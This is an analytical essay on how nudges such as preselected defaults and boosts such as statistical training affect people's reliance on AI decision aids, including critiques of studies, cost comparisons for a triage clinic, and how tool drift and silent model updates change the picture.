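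A trained doctor can also redo the calculation when the base rate changes. Suppose she moves to a clinic where 50 in 1,000 patients are ill, and the software still flags 90% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients per 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 9 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 89 | 86 |
| Risk for a flagged patient | 9 in 98 (about 9%) | 45 in 131 (about 34%) |
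| Risk for an unflagged patient | 1 in 902 (about 0.1%) | 5 in 869 (about 0.6%) |

A flagged patient in the second clinic is nearly four times as likely to be ill as one in the first, even though the software is the same. A doctor who had only memorised "9%" from a leaflet would be badly wrong there, which is why the training counts as a long-term boost and the leaflet as a short-term one. A trained doctor still has to find out from someone else how common the illness is in the new clinic and whether the software's error rates are the same there.

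### Teaching people to count cases

Written with probabilities, the calculation for the first clinic is

Risk if flagged = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.092

This calculation applies Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. With natural frequencies, it becomes 9 / (9 + 89). The counts are easier to use because they already include the base rate.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 problems like the mammogram example. Without any teaching, the students solved 16% of the problems when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs also found a large advantage for natural frequencies, but scores were much lower, at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. One reason most people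 still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies is that many of them converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

Teaching people to construct the counts themselves seems to work better, and the skill lasts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's computer tutorial, which took less than two hours, taught some people to convert probabilities into counts and others to put the probabilities into Bayes's theorem. The first group did better immediately after training and retained more 15 weeks later. Ruscio describes a similar experiment in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, in which 113 students learned either the theorem or one of three ways of laying out counts (a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree). All groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem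 solved fewer than the others. Perhaps someone who has forgotten a formula can still imagine 1,000 patients and sort them into groups.

The skill also carries over to harder problems. After medical students practised with natural frequencies on problems with one test and two possible results, they solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems in which a test had three possible results.

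All these experiments scored answers to written problems. They did not test whether the training changed how people used a decision aid, and that question still seems to be open. A doctor could calculate the 9% correctly and still ignore the alerts, because ten false alarms for each real one are tiresome or because she thinks she can spot the illness herself.

The closest experiment, in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied base rates and reliance together but did not train anyone. Its 46 online participants judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using ten symptoms that the three diseases can share. They answered, saw an AI system's diagnosis, and answered again. One version of the system had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases, as could happen if developers collected the data during an outbreak. With the balanced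 version, people became better over time at judging when to rely on the system. The unbalanced version disrupted this learning, and its bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

That result suggests that training in base rates could also help people recognize when they should distrust an aid. A doctor who knows that dengue is rare where she works, for example, has reason to be suspicious of software that diagnoses it in every third patient.

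To test whether the training reduces underreliance, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of doctors to receive it and have all of them work with the same alerts for several weeks. They could then compare how many flagged patients the trained and untrained doctors sent for scans, particularly after a run of false alarms.

### Training people to judge themselves

Training in base rates doesn't help people who ignore an aid because they overrate their own skill. Psychologists have found that people who do badly at a task are especially likely to overrate themselves, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. One explanation is that people need the same skills to do a task well and to notice their mistakes.

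*Knowing About Knowing* describes a tutorial meant to correct this. The experimenters gave 249 people logic questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. Participants answered each question, saw an AI system's advice, and answered again. They did this for a set of six questions, then four practice questions, then another six. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right. Half received the tutorial during the practice questions. It showed them the correct answers and, when they had chosen wrongly, explained why their answer was wrong. The other half did the same practice questions without feedback.

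In the first set, the 101 people who overestimated their score had a RAIR of 0.27, compared with 0.58 for those who judged their score accurately. The table shows results for people who misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial.

| | Final accuracy, before → after | RAIR, before → after | RSR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who had overestimated themselves | 46% → 51% | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.52 |
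| 37 people who had underestimated themselves | 73% → 55% | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.30 |

The tutorial appears to have helped overconfident people and harmed underconfident ones. After correcting for multiple tests, the losses were statistically significant but the gains were not. The experimenters suggest that the underconfident people may have learned that they were better than they thought and then overrated themselves, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to use it.

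But the table could look much the same if the tutorial had done nothing. The experimenters sorted people by the gap between their estimated and actual scores, so people who had been lucky in the first set were more likely to be classed as underestimating themselves, and unlucky people as overestimating. Such luck tends not to carry over, so both groups would have moved toward the average of about 57% in the second set anyway. RSR is particularly noisy here because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set. A fairer comparison, between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not, showed no significant difference in accuracy, RAIR or RSR on the second set.

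The same problem weakens the evidence that overconfidence causes underreliance. Participants estimated their scores after seeing the advice. Anyone who had rejected correct advice scored lower, which made them more likely to count as overestimating themselves. Some of the link between overconfidence and low RAIR therefore comes from how overconfidence was measured. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it raised people's confidence by changing the pay rule instead of sorting people by their results.

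The tutorial may also have made the AI seem less accurate than it was. The AI was right on only two of the four practice questions but on four of the six questions in each set.

### Looking for the aid's mistakes

Another training exercise had the same flaw. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI system was right on eight of every ten reviews, but the experimenters did not tell participants this. The system highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its verdict. Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups did a "debugging" exercise. For each of eight reviews, they corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the system's verdict was right. They then learned whether they had been correct and which highlights they had missed.

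He and colleagues hoped that people would learn when to trust the system, but among those who did the exercise, RAIR fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and accuracy from 67% to 63%, while RSR hardly changed (0.64 to 0.61). RAIR fell most, from 0.43 to 0.29, in the group that saw the system's worst mistakes first. This fits earlier findings that bad first impressions last, but it is weak evidence that the order mattered, because the changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The control group, which worked through the same eight reviews without feedback, did not differ significantly from the others either. The exercise may have lowered reliance, but the experiment supports only the conclusion that it failed to raise it.

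After the first set, participants thought the system had been right on an average of 5.8 reviews in ten, when it had been right on 8. The least accurate quarter of participants, who most needed the system's help, gave the lowest estimate, 4.7, while the most accurate quarter gave 6.9.

The exercise could not easily correct this, because the system was right on only four of the eight practice reviews. Suppose someone thinks the system is right 60% of the time and is as sure of this as if she had watched it on 10 reviews. Under the updating rule that Biswas and colleagues used, the practice should lower her estimate to (6 + 4) / 18, or 56%, which is further from the truth. If the system had been right on six of the eight, her estimate should have risen to 67%.

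Designers have a reason to include extra mistakes in training, since people can't learn to recognise errors they never see. But they should then tell people how often the aid is right in normal use. A lesson for the delivery dispatcher could include ten cases where the aid was wrong and ten where it was right, as long as the dispatcher is told that the aid gets 85 deliveries in 100 right.

### Changing people's confidence

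Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, propose raising or lowering people's confidence directly. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether share prices would rise or fall over three days. For each of 20 predictions, people answered on a scale from −100 (a fall) to 100 (a rise), saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers treated an answer far from zero as confident. They told people that the AI was 51% accurate on some questions and 80% accurate on others.

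When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 23% of the time if they were confident and 42% of the time if they were not. Confident people switched only 30% of the time even when they read that the AI was 80% accurate. The next table separates correct advice from wrong advice.

| | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | Switched to wrong advice | Kept their own correct answer (RSR) |
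|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 27.9% | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Less confident answers | 41.2% | 43.2% | 56.8% |

Takayanagi and colleagues calculate from this that lowering confidence could improve performance by up to 47.6%. That figure is the relative increase in how often people accept correct advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, not an increase in the accuracy of their decisions. It is also a projection, because the experimenters compared answers that people gave with more or less confidence and did not change anyone's confidence. The questions on which people feel less confident may differ in other ways, so lowering their confidence might not have the same effect.

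The figures also show the drawback of lowering everyone's confidence. Less confident people accepted wrong advice about as often as correct advice, and their RAIR and RSR add up to 0.98, about what blind following would produce. For confident people the sum is 1.07. If the dispatcher's RAIR rose by 13.3 percentage points and her RSR fell by 22.3, the differences in the table, she would gain about 34 right answers per 1,000 deliveries with her 85% accurate aid and lose about 23. Her accuracy would rise by about one percentage point. With a 75% accurate aid, she would gain 30 and lose 39.

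Takayanagi and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by lowering people's confidence only when the AI is right and raising it only when the AI is wrong. But a system that could identify its wrong predictions could correct them. A more realistic version would adjust confidence on types of question where the person or the AI is known to be weak. The system would also need to estimate the person's confidence, which simple models classified as high or low with only about 67% accuracy.

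Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing the tone of what people read. They wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary without changing the facts, and people were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one. The correlation between the strength of the tone and confidence was weak (0.22). Rewriting a summary to change a reader's confidence would be a nudge, since she learns nothing about her own accuracy. Calibration, which brings people's confidence into line with how often they are right, would be a boost, and Takayanagi and colleagues distinguish it from changing the tone.

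### Lessons about machine learning

Employers can also teach staff how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. *Knowing About Knowing* cites two experiments by Chiang and colleagues on such lessons. In one, lessons in machine-learning literacy led people who were good at the task to rely less on wrong advice but had no effect on people who were bad at it. In the other, a brief lesson explained that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data, and people then relied less on the model's wrong advice in such cases.

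Both lessons reduced overreliance, but an employer whose staff reject good advice needs them to rely on the aid more. Teaching the dispatcher that models fail on unfamiliar data might help her on mountain roads, where her aid is weak, but it gives her no reason to follow it more in the city. Her lesson would also have to cover the aid's strengths, and *Knowing About Knowing* recommends showing the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI.

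Lessons cannot replace feedback during use either. The students who resisted a chatbot's false claims still did not come to distrust it. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A lesson can teach people that aids make mistakes, but they may still need someone to confirm which advice was wrong.

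Another concern is that the literacy lessons helped only people who were already good at the task. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts require thought and motivation and can therefore increase inequality. If the same pattern held for lessons meant to reduce underreliance, the average improvement in a workplace could hide a group of staff who had not improved. An employer can check by splitting staff into more and less accurate groups and comparing trained with untrained staff within each. Using accuracy measured well before the training keeps a lucky or unlucky week from deciding who is in which group.

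## How do nudges and boosts compare on size, cost and staying power?

Training takes staff time and helps some people more than others, so an employer needs to know whether it achieves more than a default would. Advocates of boosts expect nudges to have larger effects at first and boosts to have longer-lasting ones. The few trials that have tested both support this only weakly.

### Trials that tested both

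In spring 2019, researchers tested a nudge and a boost to get nurses in a Dutch hospital to clean their hands more often. One ward had nudge posters, which presented clean hands as part of caring for the patient. Another had boost posters, which gave the risks as counts (for example, one patient in twenty catches an infection in hospital) so that nurses would understand them better. A third ward had no posters. An observer recorded whether nurses cleaned their hands at 348 moments when they should have. The observer did two rounds before the posters went up, one while they were up, and one a week later, after the researchers had taken them down.

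Compliance rose by 35.8 percentage points in the nudge ward and by 21.4 in the boost ward. After the posters came down, it fell by 13.9 points in the nudge ward and rose by 2.6 in the boost ward. The nudge lost over a third of its effect in a week, but the two wards ended up nearly level, at about 22 and 24 points above where they had started.

Even that pattern is uncertain. The last round covered only 67 moments, or about 22 per ward, so each ward's compliance rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. In an analysis of all three wards together, neither intervention had a statistically significant effect in that round. Each intervention ran in a single ward, so a change in that ward's staff or workload could have produced the same figures. The boost posters gave nurses ready-made counts, so they were at most a short-term boost.

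A longer trial compared nudging and boosting to save energy in student dormitories for 29 weeks from November 2021. Another team had already studied the question online in *Boosting or nudging energy consumption?* (Caballero and Ploner, 2022). All the students in the dormitory trial could look up their own electricity use and find energy-saving tips. The nudged group saw their use on a graph beside the average for the other participants, and could sign a pledge to save 10%. The boosted group had stickers on the stove, fridge and bathroom door, with a code they could scan for a new tip each week. A comparison group received plain figures and a list of links.

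The boosted students used 6.3% less electricity than the comparison group, which received plain information, and the nudged students used 20.4% more. Only the difference between the boosted and nudged groups was statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the boost worked better than plain information. Most of the boost's lead over the nudge came from high consumption in the nudged group. These two groups may have differed from the start, because they already differed significantly in the first four weeks, when the boosted students had seen only a few tips. The researchers had no record of electricity use before the trial to check this. Only 65 of the 98 students who signed up remained in the analysis, and with groups that small, a few heavy users could strongly affect the results.

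It is also unclear whether the boost built any competence. Boosted students opened more tips and became more confident that they could save energy, but they did not score significantly higher than the others on a measure of energy-saving competence. The electricity tips did not reduce their use of warm water, although a general skill might have carried over. The tips continued until the end of the trial, so it did not test whether any effect would last without them.

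Other comparisons have had different results. In one earlier test, a boost was less effective than a nudge. A trial with 77 households in Monaco combined the two. Households that received both information and a savings goal were more likely to cut their electricity use, and a modest goal worked better than an ambitious one.

### The nearest evidence on decision aids

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of a decision aid to a nudge or a boost and compared their reliance. The closest substitute is a meta-analysis by Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), *Interaction Context is Key*, which pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, meaning about 59% of people who received an intervention would score better than the average person who did not. Changes to the context in which people encountered the algorithm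 had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations, or about 71% on the same comparison.

Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task as more objective. Both are nudges, so the result is weak evidence that nudges reduce aversion more than boosts do. But the meta-analysis grouped interventions by whether they targeted the person, the algorithm or the context, not by whether they were nudges or boosts. It also measured aversion, so a message that made people accept any advice, good or bad, would count as a success.

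Some evidence suggests that practice can teach people to tell good advice from bad. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised a cancer diagnosis task with or without an AI aid, then did the task with or without it. Among those who had the aid for the task, people who had also practised with it departed from its correct advice less often. They also resisted its wrong advice more when the cutoff for counting the AI's prediction as "malignant" was 95% probability, but with another cutoff the two groups did not differ in how much they resisted it.

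In the same experiment, having the aid during the task improved people's calibration by 0.060. People who had used it only in practice and then worked alone were 0.034 better calibrated than people who had never used it. As a rough estimate, then, practice with the aid preserved a little over half the benefit of having it available.

Greater statistical skill does not necessarily make people use an aid more. In two studies where people forecast students' percentile scores, those with higher statistical numeracy were more reluctant to use a statistical model, even though its forecasts were more accurate. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to measure how training affects reliance instead of assuming that more skilled users will follow a good aid.

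### How large are the effects?

Pooled estimates of nudge effects are large, but their correction is just as informative. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) covered more than 200 publications on all kinds of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

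Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect, which inflates such averages. When Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted Mertens and colleagues' data for this publication bias, the average effect shrank to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The average mixes very different interventions, so it does not show that every nudge fails. Automatic enrolment greatly raised participation in pension plans, while letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours' cut consumption by only about 2%, according to figures in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*.

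DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the publication bias by using the full records of two US organisations that run nudge trials for governments. In trials published in academic journals, nudges increased the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the organisations' own 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

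The government trials mostly tested letters, emails and similar messages, so 1.4 points is a better guide to the effect of an "algorithms are standard here" email than to the effect of preselection. If such an email made the dispatcher follow her aid in an extra 1.4% of disagreements, she would get about 2 more deliveries right per 1,000, compared with 30 more from a default with a 20-point effect.

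Boosts have no comparable pooled estimate. Herzog and Hertwig list examples by the problem each boost addresses, and the outcomes would be hard to average because they range from reading medical test results to children's progress in mathematics. Publication bias may have inflated the results of boost trials too, but without a pooled estimate there is no way to tell by how much. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, cites an argument that financial education has had limited success at best, but responds that it seems to work better when it teaches simple rules and when people learn shortly before they need to act.

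### What remains after the intervention ends

Some nudges last for years because nobody removes them. Then Do Better's *Consumer green energy default choice is sticky* describes two Swiss field studies that covered more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses. When renewable electricity became the standard option, about 80% of customers stayed with it, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. But a customer only has to accept an electricity contract once, while a person with a decision aid chooses again in every case and can be disappointed by the default each time. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, acceptance of a default that usually paid slightly less than the alternative collapsed within three trials.

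Home energy reports are a closer parallel, because acting on them takes repeated effort. Allcott and Rogers (2012) studied these reports in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*. The reports, which utilities were mailing to more than five million US households, compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and give saving tips. Households cut their use within days of each of the first few reports, but the reductions faded quickly in the months before the next one. This cycle weakened as more reports arrived, which Allcott and Rogers attribute to households buying more efficient equipment or forming new habits. Someone applying the reversibility criterion could mistake either change for a boost.

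Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separate equipment from habits in data from 38 field experiments. After the first resident has moved out, they compare homes that received reports with homes that did not. Habits leave with the resident, so any saving that remains in the home must come from equipment such as insulation or an efficient boiler. An employer could use the same idea in reverse by following a nurse who has worked with a preselected aid to a ward without preselection. Any change that goes with her is a habit or a skill, and the employer can tell which from her RAIR and RSR on the new ward.

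The best evidence that boosts last is the statistics tutorial, whose effect had not faded after 15 weeks, though it measured only answers to written problems. The claim that boosts outlast nudges rests on that tutorial, a week of data from one hospital ward, and the reasonable argument that skills last longer than the effect of a poster.

### What each one costs

Hertwig distinguishes decision costs, the time and attention that choosing takes, from error costs, which depend on how many mistakes people make and how serious they are. A default has low decision costs because one designer sets it up and users can leave it alone, but its error costs can be high if it suits the average case and not the one at hand. The time that boosts take from users varies widely. In Hertwig's examples, a writing exercise that reduces test anxiety takes 5–10 minutes, and a course that teaches first-year university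 women to assess and resist the risk of sexual assault takes 12 hours.

Lessons on AI can be short as well. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which five three-minute videos explained AI and showed good and bad ways to use ChatGPT. Viewers knew more about AI and felt more capable than a control group that spent the same time on something else. The experiment did not show that viewers then relied on AI more selectively.

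Suppose a clinic has 30 triage nurses, who sort patients by how urgently they need care, and together they see 1,000 patients a week. The nurses are 70% accurate and their triage aid is 85% accurate, like the dispatcher and her aid, and the nurses also follow the aid in only 40% of disagreements. A two-hour course for all 30 would take 60 hours of staff time. If it raised their accuracy by one percentage point for a year, they would sort 520 more patients correctly, which works out to about seven minutes of staff time per patient. The time is therefore a weak objection to training, and the bigger risk is that the course does not work.

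A default like the dispatcher's, with its gain of 3 points, would get 1,560 more patients a year sorted correctly and take perhaps a day of a designer's time. But about 1,090 patients whom the nurses would have sorted correctly would instead get the aid's wrong answer. A course that raised accuracy by 4 points among the nurses who absorbed it would match the default only if three-quarters of all the nurses absorbed it. The clinic would also have to train every new nurse, while the default would work from a newcomer's first shift.

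Hertwig adds that if training permanently removes a bias, nobody can use that bias to steer people later. In a game-theoretical analysis he cites, policymakers choose a default for this reason, even though a boost would be better in the short term for both them and the public. It is unclear how often real policymakers reason this way, but a clinic that expects to change its policy often might well value staff who accept whatever suggestion appears on the screen.

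### Hertwig's rules, applied to a triage clinic

Hertwig proposes six rules for choosing between a nudge and a boost. He treats the first four as requirements that no other advantage can outweigh, and the last two as factors to weigh among the costs and benefits. His main examples are choices people make for themselves, such as how much to save or what to eat, so the rules need some adjustment for a nurse who decides on behalf of patients.

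**Rule 1: nudge if people lack the ability or motivation to learn.** Nurses can learn to count cases, so ability should rarely be a problem at the clinic. Motivation might be low if the course falls at the end of a night shift or the nurses think the aid is meant to replace them. In that case a default would help more than the course. But Hertwig warns that tired or unmotivated people are also less likely to undo a default that is wrong for them. The nurses who most need preselection may be the worst at catching its errors, so the clinic should check their RSR in particular.

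**Rule 2: boost if people's goals are unknown, varied or in conflict.** An organ donation default, for example, will register some people who do not want to be donors. Triage nurses mostly share the goal of seeing the sickest patients first, which favours a default. Goals conflict over borderline patients, because sending more of them to the urgent queue catches more emergencies but makes everyone in that queue wait longer. If the aid's developer struck that balance differently from the clinic, preselection would impose the developer's choice on every patient. The clinic could adjust the aid's threshold or teach the nurses what balance it reflects. Nurses' differing preferences matter less here than people's preferences do in Hertwig's examples, because the patients bear the consequences.

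**Rule 3 excludes nudges that work only if people do not notice them.** Hertwig applies a version of the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which holds that officials should not adopt policies they could not defend in public. People must also be able to see how an intervention affects them, since someone can notice how a menu is arranged without realising that the arrangement changes what they choose. A preselected triage category passes if the clinic tells the nurses that the software fills it in, why, and that people tend to leave such answers unchanged. Hiding the override button in a submenu would fail. Telling nurses about the default might weaken its effect, which the clinic could check by measuring their reliance before and after telling them.

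**Rule 4 is to boost if those who design the choices may not have people's interests at heart.** Suppose the company that sells the aid also sets its defaults, and is paid more when staff accept more of the aid's recommendations. Nurses then need to be able to judge the company's claims. An advertisement might say that the aid halves missed emergencies when the number has fallen from 2 to 1 in every 1,000 patients. Hertwig calls it a nudge by industry to quote benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute ones, and statistical training is a defence against it. He also describes doctors who order unnecessary tests because they fear being sued. A nurse who follows the aid mainly so that nobody can blame her is in a similar position, and preselection would give her one more reason not to speak up.

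**Rule 5 is to boost if the behaviour should last and carry over to other settings.** A rearranged school cafeteria does not affect what students buy on the way home, and preselection at one clinic does not affect a nurse's decisions on shifts elsewhere. Hertwig qualifies the rule with "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), and at a clinic they may not be. If most of the nurses stay for only a month, much of the benefit of training goes to their next employers, and the clinic gets more from a default.

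**Rule 6 is to consider the other kind of intervention if one is likely to have harmful side effects.** Hertwig's example is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to do something less good, such as snacking all afternoon after a salad at lunch. A nurse who sees an answer already filled in might examine the patient less carefully, so that her own judgment gets worse and she is less able to catch the aid's mistakes. Training can also backfire, as may have happened with the "debugging" exercise, after which people followed a good AI system less often. Hertwig does not assume that boosts are safer in this respect. The clinic could try each intervention on a few shifts and, for a random sample of patients, have the nurses record their own answer before seeing the aid's. If those first answers became less accurate, that would be an early sign that the default was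 causing harm. A falling RAIR would be an early sign of harm from the training.

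## What does each intervention do, in principle, when the tool changes?

The comparisons so far have treated the aid's accuracy as fixed, but a firm may use the same aid for years, and its accuracy can rise or fall over time (tool drift). Once the aid is less accurate than its users, a default that favors it does harm, and so does a lesson that taught them to trust it.

### How an aid's accuracy changes

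An aid can get worse even if nobody touches it, because its cases have changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe three forms of this:

- Covariate shift: the aid meets a different mix of cases, but each kind of case still turns out as it did before. The dispatcher's firm might win a contract to supply remote farms, so that the aid has to predict more of the routes it handles worst.
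- Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before, as when flu spreads in winter. A doctor trained in base rates can redo her calculation if someone tells her the new rate.
- Concept drift: the same kind of case now turns out differently. If the firm shortens its delivery windows from four hours to two, some vans that used to count as on time are now late, but the aid still predicts by the old standard.

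The cases a tool handles can change within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had about a third fewer patients by then but got 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained of too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. The higher share may be due to cancelled operations, which left the wards with sicker patients.

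A tool's accuracy can also decline slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a different sepsis model, built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, performed on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010.

The aid itself can change too. Many newer aids send each question to a model on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change that model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call an update silent if it materially affects what users see and the supplier does not disclose it. The supplier might retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions it receives, or send some questions to a different model.

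Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept a public log of changes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the company's published evaluations. DeepSeek made ten releases under one model name over nineteen months. An "85% accurate" figure on a supplier's website may therefore describe an earlier model.

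To find out how often hosted models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted language models and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, about one per model every 14 months. None of the suppliers they contacted confirmed a change. The method can't tell whether a model got better or worse, or whether the supplier only changed its hardware.

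### Persistence and adjustment

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's reversibility criterion concerns whether an effect persists, meaning that people rely on the aid just as much after the intervention ends. When the intervention stays but the aid changes (drift), the question is whether reliance adjusts, falling when the aid gets worse and rising when it gets better. An intervention can pass either test and fail the other.

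| | Reliance adjusts to the aid's accuracy | Reliance does not adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Effect persists after the intervention ends | A skill of checking the aid against outcomes | A remembered fact ("this aid is 85% accurate") or a habit of accepting its answers |
| Effect ends with the intervention | A default that someone monitors and resets | A default that nobody looks at again |

Hertwig's rule of using boosts when behaviour should last makes sense for healthy eating, because eating well remains good for people. Reliance on a decision aid is useful only while the aid performs better than its users, so an employer should want people to keep their skills but adjust their reliance as the aid's performance changes.

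### What a fall in accuracy does

Suppose the dispatcher is right 70% of the time alone, and her aid is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that preselecting the aid's recommendation makes her follow it in 90% of disagreements instead of 40%, whether or not it is right. Later the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, and nobody notices.

| | Aid right 85% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
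| No default (follows the aid in 40% of disagreements) | 76% | 66% |
| Default (follows the aid in 90% of disagreements) | 83.5% | 61% |

The default makes her follow the aid in an additional half of the cases where they disagree. By the gain formula for defaults, this raises her accuracy by 7.5 points before the fall, when the aid is 15 points more accurate than she is, and lowers it by 5 points afterwards, when the aid is 10 points less accurate.

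Even so, a default that nobody changes can improve her results overall. It raises her accuracy by 7.5 percentage points before the fall and lowers it by 5 points after, so she does better with it unless more than 60% of deliveries come after the fall. If 3,000 of 10,000 deliveries come after the fall, she gets 7,675 right with the default and 7,300 without it. If 7,000 do, she gets 6,775 right with it and 6,900 without.

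A default that increases reliance equally whether the aid is good or bad helps overall as long as the aid's average accuracy over the whole period is higher than the user's. The strength of the default does not change this break-even point. If the aid's accuracy falls from 85% to 60% and 60% of deliveries come after the fall, its average accuracy is 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70%, the same as the user's. If its accuracy fell to 40% instead, the default would lose overall once more than a third of deliveries came after the fall.

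A taught fact becomes outdated in the same way. If the employer had instead taught her that the aid is right 85% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, and she had then followed it in 90% of disagreements, her accuracy after the fall would also be 61%. The lesson is also harder to undo, because the employer can switch off preselection for everyone in a minute but has to reach every dispatcher to correct what they believe.

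A persistent habit of accepting the aid's answers causes similar trouble. If the employer discovers the fall in accuracy and switches off preselection, a dispatcher whose reliance drops back to 40% will be 66% accurate, while one who keeps the habit will stay at 61%.

Skill at telling good advice from bad offers more protection. A dispatcher with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.6 was about 89% accurate with the 85% aid. If both rates stay the same after the fall, she will be 75% accurate, better than she or the aid would be alone, even if she doesn't notice the change. But the rates will stay the same only if the aid's new mistakes are as easy to spot as its old ones. If she has learned to distrust it on mountain roads and it starts failing in the city, her RSR will drop.

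Telling people that they can change a default may not be enough to get them to do it, even when the default serves them badly. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code, to shorten long waits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company added notices at startup and an easier way to change the setting, but most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed it after about five weeks. Some of those users may have preferred faster answers, so keeping the default was not necessarily a mistake.

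### How long it takes to notice

To detect a fall, someone has to compare the aid's recent results with what a good aid and a bad one would each produce. A wrong answer is 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, times as likely from a 60% accurate aid as from an 85% accurate one. A right answer is only 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7, times as likely. Multiplying these factors together over a run of outcomes gives the strength of the evidence for a fall. For 10 wrong answers and 15 right ones, it is

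(0.40/0.15)¹⁰ × (0.60/0.85)¹⁵ ≈ 98

So 25 typical outcomes from the worse aid provide evidence of about 100 to 1 that its accuracy has fallen. In general, if accuracy falls from p to q, the average number of outcomes needed is

Outcomes needed ≈ ln(bar) / D, where D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The bar is the strength of evidence required, here 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average information per outcome, measured in nats (one nat multiplies the evidence by about 2.7). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) presents the classical proof that, when false alarms must be rare, no method can have a shorter average delay than this.

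The table assumes that a dispatcher learns the outcome of one delivery in eight. The last column is for fifty dispatchers who pool the outcomes they learn.

| Aid's accuracy falls from 85% to | Information per outcome (nats) | Outcomes needed | Deliveries needed by one dispatcher | Deliveries needed from each of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.183 | 25 | 200 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.072 | 64 | 510 | 10 |
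| 80% | 0.009 | 510 | 4,080 | 82 |

A 5-point fall in the aid's accuracy takes about twenty times as long to detect as a 25-point fall. For this dispatcher, the delay does no harm, because an 80% accurate aid is still better than she is. Following it in 90% of disagreements would make her 79% accurate, compared with 74% if she followed it in 40%. A colleague who is right 83% of the time alone would be worse off with the default after the same 5-point fall, and would still need about 510 outcomes to detect it.

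These averages apply to someone who knows how large a fall to look for and sees a fair sample of outcomes. If customers call only when a van is late, the dispatcher will hear about late vans that the aid missed but not about on-time vans that it wrongly flagged.

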